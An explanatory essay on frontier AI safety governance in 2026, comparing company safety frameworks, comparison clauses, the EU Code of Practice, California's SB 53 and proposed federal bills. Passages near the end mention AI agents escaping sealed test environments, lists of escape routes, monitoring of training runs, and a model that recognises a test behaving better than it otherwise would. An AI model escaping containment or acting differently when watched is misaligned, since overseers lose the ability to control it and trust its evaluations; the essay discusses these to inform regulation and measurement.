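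OpenAI had removed manipulation from its main framework, but the EU Code makes it one of four risks that companies must address. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet the Code and California's SB 53, therefore includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation. The tiers don't show that OpenAI's safeguards against manipulation became any stronger.

OpenAI now has one framework of its own and another for regulators. Anthropic also keeps separate documents for legal requirements, such as those of California's SB 53, that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy. This weakens California's control over the companies, because a developer can put its more ambitious promises in a document the law doesn't cover and change them freely. SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the law did not prevent this.

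OpenAI's practice has also moved ahead of its written framework. After the Hugging Face incident, it isolated risky training work from the internet and extended its monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new framework was on the way. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as Critical under the April 2025 version of the framework. The old threshold still triggered stronger safeguards, even though OpenAI had concluded that its framework needed to go further.

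### Comparison clauses as written

The comparison clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies when another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires for that danger, on these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
- It judges that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
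- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Anthropic wrote such a clause before OpenAI did, in an October 2024 footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that remained in the 2025 version. Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. All three companies adopted some version of the clause within about six months. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic describes its earlier commitment as applying regardless of what other developers did, which leaves out the exception in the footnote.

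The 2026 policy has different comparison clauses, which mostly push Anthropic towards stricter practices. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research. If Anthropic clearly leads, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but need not delay.

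These clauses leave a gap. Suppose Anthropic isn't in the lead, and only two of its three competitors with highly capable models can show that they have contained the risk. Neither promise to delay applies, because one requires Anthropic to be in the lead and the other requires all its competitors to have strong safeguards. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing. If it goes ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its trustees must approve the risk report, and it must explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors'.

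### How weak practice can spread

A comparison clause rests on the idea that safeguards achieve little if people can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 people a year ask company A's model for help with a weapon, and everyone it turns away tries a similar model from company B. The table shows how many get help from either company.

| Share of attempts B blocks | People who get help if A blocks 99% | People who get help if A blocks 60% |
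|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 505 | 700 |
| 95% | 60 | 430 |

If B blocks nothing, A's safeguards make no difference and A can loosen them without adding harm. If B blocks half of the attempts, A could drop to blocking 60% and still be more protective than B, but 195 more people would get help. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out the second change. Most of the protection comes from that condition, which depends on OpenAI's own estimate of how good a competitor's safeguards are and how many people would switch.

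If A underestimates B's safeguards and drops to 60%, a third company with the same clause can point to A as well as B, and the weakest developer's practice gradually becomes everyone's minimum. A may also stay at 60% after B improves to 95%, making A the weak point. OpenAI's last condition would then require A to tighten again, if A treats the condition as continuing and keeps checking its competitors.

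The EU Code has a different kind of comparison, which lets a company do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model it has good grounds to consider safe. The company must know the reference model well, which usually means having built it. It must also foresee no materially different ways the new model could cause the harm in question, find that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of the relevant abilities, and know of no other difference that would make the new model more dangerous.

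OpenAI's clause lets a company respond to another company's dangerous model, while the Code's clause lets it rely on a model that seems safe. If the original assessment of that model missed something, the Code's clause can let a weak practice carry over to the new one, much as hip implants inherited the flaws of older devices. The ban on higher scores should limit gradual drift, at least for abilities that the quick tests can detect. It also makes the exemption nearly useless for a new flagship model, which a company builds to score higher.

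### Who can change the public rules, and how fast

| Rule | Who can change it | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The Commission's AI Office organises reviews, with industry and others | "As appropriate", with no fixed interval in the AI Act |
| European harmonised standards | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | Drafting usually takes years |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology | Recommendations by 1 January 2027, then yearly |
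| White House accord | The signatories and the administration | None |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 about ten weeks later. If California's Department of Technology recommends a change in January 2027 and the legislature passes it that autumn, it will normally take effect in January 2028. At Anthropic's pace, a company would release about five models between the recommendation and the change taking effect. The yearly recommendations also cover only the law's definitions, such as which models and developers count as frontier. Stricter safeguards would have to be proposed separately, which legislators can do at any time.

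Under SB 53, companies can change their frameworks faster than the state can change the rules. Each large developer must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer can therefore legally loosen its framework as long as it explains why. Critics can challenge the explanation, but no official has to accept it.

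*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI standards are unlikely to remain sufficient for even a year. It notes that in less than a year, ChatGPT went through two new underlying models and gained the ability to handle images. It proposes a permanent board to keep audit methods current, instead of a fixed set of methods. Such rapid change is a good reason not to write particular tests into law. It is less of a problem for the EU Code or SB 53, which go out of date more slowly because they leave most of the choice of tests to companies.

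Replacing the Code with European standards may slow revision further. The Commission can organise a review of the Code on its own, while a change to a standard has to go through committees and national bodies and then be accepted by the Commission. A standard would give companies the full presumption of conformity, but it might also be more specific than the Code and so need revising more often.

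The accord is the easiest of these texts to change because it binds nobody. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes it as a path towards self-regulation and mostly approves of it. The signatories agreed on their first deadlines about nine weeks after signing, much faster than a legislature would have. But they could abandon those deadlines just as quickly, without having to consult anyone or give reasons.

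In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI urges governments to adopt "consensus safeguards today" and strengthen the rules as AI becomes more capable. This would work well if the first law also specified who must review the safeguards, and when.

### What "state of the art" requires

A legislature can avoid constant amendments by requiring whatever practices are best at the time. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter outlines "state-of-the-art practices". Under such a standard, a company's duties can grow without any change to the text, but only if "state of the art" means more than what most companies do.

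German law has long used separate phrases for these possibilities. In a 1978 decision on a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, the Federal Constitutional Court explained the difference:

- "Generally recognised rules of technology" are what most practitioners accept. A court can establish this fairly easily, but the rules always lag behind the newest methods.
- The "state of technology" is the front of technical development. A method can count before most of the trade has adopted it, so courts have to settle disputes between engineers.
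- The "state of science and technology" requires the precautions that current science considers necessary. If nobody can yet build them, the authorities may not license the plant.

The Code's glossary supports a demanding reading of "state of the art", which it places at the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. California's SB 53 is worded more weakly, requiring developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", which would not yet include a practice that one company has pioneered.

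Since August 2026, OpenAI has monitored every reinforcement-learning run and every evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. The monitoring takes an estimated 20% or so as much computing power as the work it covers. Under the Code, the AI Office could tell another developer that this is feasible and ask why it does less. In California, however, that developer could reply that most companies don't do it. The argument for the Code's approach resembles Learned Hand's argument about tugboat radios, but a regulator can make it before anyone gets hurt.

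Somebody still has to apply the demanding reading. The companies that signed the Code have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. The taskforce is a sensible place to share methods, but the companies would all save money if they agreed that a costly new safeguard was still experimental. The AI Office could counter this by publishing a list, perhaps once a year, of the safeguards it regards as state of the art and the companies already using them. A developer that dropped a listed safeguard would then have to explain why it was no longer feasible.

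## Should standards wait until practice has matured?

A duty to follow the state of the art requires more as practice improves, but in a young field there may be little good practice to follow. None of the main camps in the AI debate thinks governments should simply wait for practice to mature. They disagree about who should write the early rules and how strict those rules should be.

### Collingridge's dilemma

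In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a timing problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. Since early predictions would often be wrong, he advised choosing options that are easy to correct later.

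Suppose a legislature can require one of two safety tests. The better test prevents $10 million of harm a year and the worse one $4 million, but nobody will know which is which for two years. If the legislature chooses today, it has an even chance of picking the better one.

| Choice | Average net benefit over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pick a test now and never change it | $70 million |
| Wait two years, then require the better test | $80 million |
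| Pick a test now and, if it proves the worse one, switch after two years at a cost of $10 million | $89 million |

In the example, waiting is better than adopting a rule nobody can change, but worse than adopting one that is cheap to correct. If switching cost more than $28 million, waiting would be the best choice. The example assumes that companies run neither test while the legislature waits, and that people find out which test is better even if nobody uses either. The second assumption is doubtful, because people often learn a test's faults only by running it.

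### Company practice as a trial for regulation

The people who promoted company safety frameworks in 2023 hoped to get that experience early. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes the policies as a first step that companies worried about safety could take themselves, and states that voluntary commitments will probably not be enough.

*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023) gave the fullest version of the argument. Paul Christiano had helped refine the idea of responsible scaling policies, but he didn't think they could replace regulation. He argued that some companies would never adopt one, that nobody would properly oversee those that did, and that the public should demand more safety than developers would volunteer. But he expected the policies to make regulation easier by showing officials what companies could already do, giving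 critics something specific to criticize, and developing procedures that a regulator would later need. If he had thought they would make regulation harder, he wrote, he would have had "significant reservations". He also thought that a sufficiently competent government would regulate immediately, so he was hardly asking anyone to wait.

In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger (2023), a researcher at Anthropic, argued that people who wanted to pause AI development altogether had no coherent policy, while good company policies were a concrete proposal and a necessary first step. In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that he had spent much of the previous few months helping to get the policies adopted. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Two of the three defenders therefore had close ties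 to the first company to publish such a policy.

Officials did learn from this trial of company policies, as Christiano had hoped, but the companies running it could also change its terms. He had singled out Anthropic's promise to define the tests for its next safety level before training models beyond the current one, and Anthropic dropped that promise in March 2025. He also valued the policy because it made a pause more likely if protective measures fell behind, but Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. Christiano had noted in 2023 that Anthropic's board could approve changes to the policy, and said that independent oversight would be better.

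### Setting the tolerable risk first

Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, objected from the start to the design of responsible scaling policies, which began with dangerous abilities that developers thought they could test for, rather than with a tolerable level of risk. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), he argued that the policies lacked core parts of basic risk management and let companies promise more than they delivered. He expected the approach to do harm by default.

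Campos compared the policies with ISO 31000 and wanted developers to build on methods like it. He thought much of the companies' work could fill in the details, but that its founding principles were wrong and "should be abandoned". He also suggested renaming the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments", because he thought scaling was hardly responsible if a company couldn't rule out a 1% risk of extinction.

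Christiano agreed with more of this than the titles suggest. He guessed that a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold, accepted that people could reasonably object to private companies causing a 1% risk of extinction, and doubted that "responsible" was the right word. But he thought an imperfect policy was significantly better than none, while Campos worried that it would reassure people who ought to be alarmed. A commenter on Christiano's post predicted regulatory capture, with companies lobbying governments to enforce a framework they had invented for themselves.

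The European Code of Practice later drew on both sides. It uses the headings of the company frameworks and requires developers to define acceptable risk in advance. But each developer chooses its own level, so one could comply with the Code while accepting a level of risk that Campos would find outrageous.

### Formal bodies for settled problems, faster partners for new ones

Roberts and Ziosi would divide the work by how well people understand each problem. They base this on 50 semi-structured interviews, which have set topics but allow follow-up questions. The interviewees included people who write standards at formal bodies, people at competing institutions such as industry consortia, and people in government and business who use the results. Roberts and Ziosi wanted this variety because standards writers have a stake in there being more standards. They relied on interviews because there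 is little public data on who drafts AI standards and no public dataset on who adopts them.

The interviewees thought international standards could play some part in governing AI, but described four difficulties:

- **Adoption.** Few companies follow the international AI standards. A certificate may also lose its value soon after a company earns it, because the model keeps changing.
- **Values.** Committees are used to settling technical disputes, but people disagree about what is fair. American regulators use a rule of thumb that flags possible discrimination if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's. One interviewee said that British equality law would forbid a system built on that rule.
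- **Participation.** A newcomer may need more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. Another interviewee contrasted well-paid corporate specialists who work on standards 80 hours a week with civil society experts who struggle to find five.
- **Speed.** An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop. Attempts to include more people slowed the work further, because new members reopened questions that a committee had nearly settled.

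Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal bodies should standardise "trailing-edge" matters, such as how a company organises its risk management. Industry consortia and government AI institutes would handle "leading-edge" ones, such as how to test the newest models, in documents they can revise quickly. For example, an ISO standard might require developers to test agents in a sealed environment and have an outsider check that it is sealed. AISI could keep the list of known escape routes and add new ones within days of their discovery.

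The study is about bias in language models, which Roberts and Ziosi say isn't meant to represent all of AI governance. Bias has a longer research history than loss of control, so even less of the work on catastrophic risk would count as trailing-edge. Most of the important decisions would then go to the faster partners, including the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers. Roberts and Ziosi warn that ISO's fast-track procedures risk corporate capture because fewer people scrutinise the text, and the same could happen outside ISO. Some of the evidence is also ageing quickly. Interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent from formal standards work, but the company now lists the ISO/IEC committee among the groups it belongs to.

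### Voluntary private standards

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) propose a smaller role for the state. They want voluntary standards set by open bodies that include industry, academics and civil society, with the government as "facilitator and backstop". Officials would hold companies to their public promises and police anticompetitive behaviour, but would not write the standards or give them the force of law.

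Mueller and Yoo don't claim that this would work perfectly. They argue that it should be compared with government as it really is, and they think governments have a poor record of choosing technical standards. In the 1990s the American government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption system that law enforcement could decrypt. A researcher found serious flaws, few people adopted it, and the government abandoned it within a few years. Companies can ignore a flawed voluntary standard, but they would have to follow a legally required one until a regulator changed it, which Mueller and Yoo consider especially dangerous when a technology is new.

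Mueller and Yoo's examples of private success are mostly about compatibility. Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth as the way to connect devices to local networks because it had better range and speed. Customers can judge a connection for themselves, but they can't judge a developer's tests for biological weapons risks. Mueller and Yoo accept that some AI standards will cost companies money without any immediate benefit. They rely on outside pressure to supply the incentive, through the threat of regulation, lawsuits, and public anger at a company that picks a lax standard over a stricter one. Roberts and Ziosi draw the opposite lesson from the internet's history. New bodies could displace ISO because everyone needed the networks to connect, and companies have less reason to cooperate on standards that protect outsiders.

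The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would be private and voluntary, but it would fit this model only if people from outside the industry had a real share in its decisions.

### The draft SAFE AI Act

In July 2023, before the first company framework was published, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argued that self-regulation was unlikely to give enough protection and that governments would have to step in, though it called for many groups to help develop the standards. In September 2026, after that summer's incidents, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups wrote to Senate leaders with a blunter demand for laws that would let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards.

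In December 2026, three members of the House of Representatives released a draft bill that would do this, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. One of them, Sara Jacobs, said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said more mildly that companies should show they have done their homework before their systems go into wide use.

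*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bills' main provisions. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

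Two other bills go less far. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but independent organisations would do the checking. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also relies on such organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act would still require companies to write safety frameworks, but a company could follow its own framework perfectly and still fail the government's standard. The government would need people who can write that standard and run the tests. CAISI lost its director in July 2026, and it would need many more specialists to station evaluators at every large developer.

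### Can anyone measure AI risk well enough to set a target?

Campos's approach and the SAFE AI Act both need a way to tell whether a company has met a target. Mueller and Yoo doubt that there is one for AI. A regulator can limit how much of a pollutant comes out of a chimney, but they think AI's risks have too many dimensions for simple measures.

Some people who want more regulation than they do also support their view. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law called for evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these requirements rely on methods "that do not yet exist", and that the blueprint presents the steps as a list when some have to come before others. A draft federal bill from the same month made "acceptable levels of catastrophic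 risk mitigation" a defined term, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. A regulator can't do much with that definition until someone knows how to check whether a company meets it.

How hard it is to show that a target has been met depends on what the target measures. By a common statistical rule, if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that its agents escape from a test environment less than once in 10,000 runs, a company therefore needs about 30,000 runs without an escape, which is feasible. To show in the same way that its models cause less than one catastrophe in 10,000 years, it would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

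The escape rate is hard to measure well, because the test runs have to resemble real use and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. A low escape rate is also weak evidence about the risk from biological weapons. But a regulator could set targets without first settling the probability of a catastrophe. The targets could cover escapes, how often people get past a model's filters, and how quickly staff notice an intrusion. The SAFE AI Act offers another way to avoid estimating that probability, because it would let CAISI limit the inputs to development, and an input such as computing power is far easier to measure than danger.

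For now, Mueller and Yoo are right about the risk that matters most. But their conclusion doesn't follow for every safety target, and a private committee would have as much trouble measuring catastrophic risk as a government would.

### Does a weak standard prepare the way for a strong one?

Christiano expected weak early policies to help bring about stronger rules, while Campos feared they would create false comfort. Mueller and Yoo give a reason to think both could happen. They argue that companies adopt stricter voluntary standards to stave off regulation, and they count this as an advantage of their system, though anyone who thinks regulation would protect people better would see it as a problem.

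Suppose a strong law would prevent $80 million of harm and has a 50% chance of passing, so it prevents $40 million on average. A voluntary standard would prevent $30 million of harm if the law fails. If the standard reduces the law's chances to 40%, the average rises to $50 million. If it reduces them to 10%, the average falls to $35 million. The standard does more good than harm as long as the law keeps more than a 20% chance of passing, but nobody knows how much a voluntary standard changes the law's chances.

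CSIS found that, up to June 2026, the most demanding American state bills had made little progress, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. The modest bills may have displaced some of the stronger ones, but that can't have happened in California, where the governor vetoed the stronger bill a year before signing the weaker one. The company policies that already existed in 2024 might have made the veto easier, though there is no good evidence that they did.

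A federal bill that Anthropic drafted is a more direct test of the question. After Politico published a leaked copy in October 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that it could forestall stronger regulation. Hashim thought the bill might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic then said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within seven weeks, members of Congress had released two bills that Hashim and his colleagues consider the strongest so far. The weak draft evidently didn't prevent stronger proposals, though it might have if it had become law.

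California's experience also lends some support to Christiano's view, since the state proposed mandatory standards about a year after passing a law that only made companies follow their own standards. But the accidents of 2026 may explain the proposal better than the earlier law does. The stronger rules are all still proposals, so it is too early to say that weak AI standards have led to strong ones.

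A weak federal law could displace strong rules much more directly by overriding state law. In their September letter, ARI and its allies ask Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. Jacobs describes hers as a floor, so California could still adopt its proposed emergency shutdowns even if Congress passed a weak law. If the federal law also set a ceiling, California would have to persuade Congress before adopting them.

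### Can any procedure revise fast enough?

A wait of 18 to 36 months, Roberts and Ziosi's figure, would be tolerable for a standard on who signs off a release, but not for a list of tests. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems from that August to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, because the technical standards weren't ready. Legislators are usually slower than standards bodies, but they agreed to this change before the standards were finished, at the end of what AI Central (2026) describes as a six-month sprint.

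American legislators have proposed fixed deadlines. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act gave a new official at the Commerce Department 180 days to write minimum requirements for company frameworks, with public comment, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. A company that released a model about every ten weeks, as Anthropic recently has, would release seven or eight before the government's standards applied to any of them. However, the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately.

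Private bodies and companies acting alone can move faster than any of these. AISI tightened its own tests within weeks of its incident. But speed also makes it easy to weaken a standard, as the companies' revisions of their frameworks show, and a slow procedure protects good clauses as well as bad ones. One answer is to let a regulator add a safeguard quickly but require it to give notice and reasons before removing one. OSHA ended up with nearly the reverse, since it could keep an old limit without evidence but had to justify every stricter one. Much of the SAFE AI Act's value would therefore depend on what the Commerce Department had to prove before tightening a standard.

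The parts of a standard also don't need to start at the same time. A legislature could require companies today to restrict internet access during tests and to have an internal auditor, with little risk of choosing the wrong method. Setting a pass mark for biological weapons tests is riskier, because if a legislature wrote today's best guess into a statute, companies might still be training models to meet it after researchers had rejected it.
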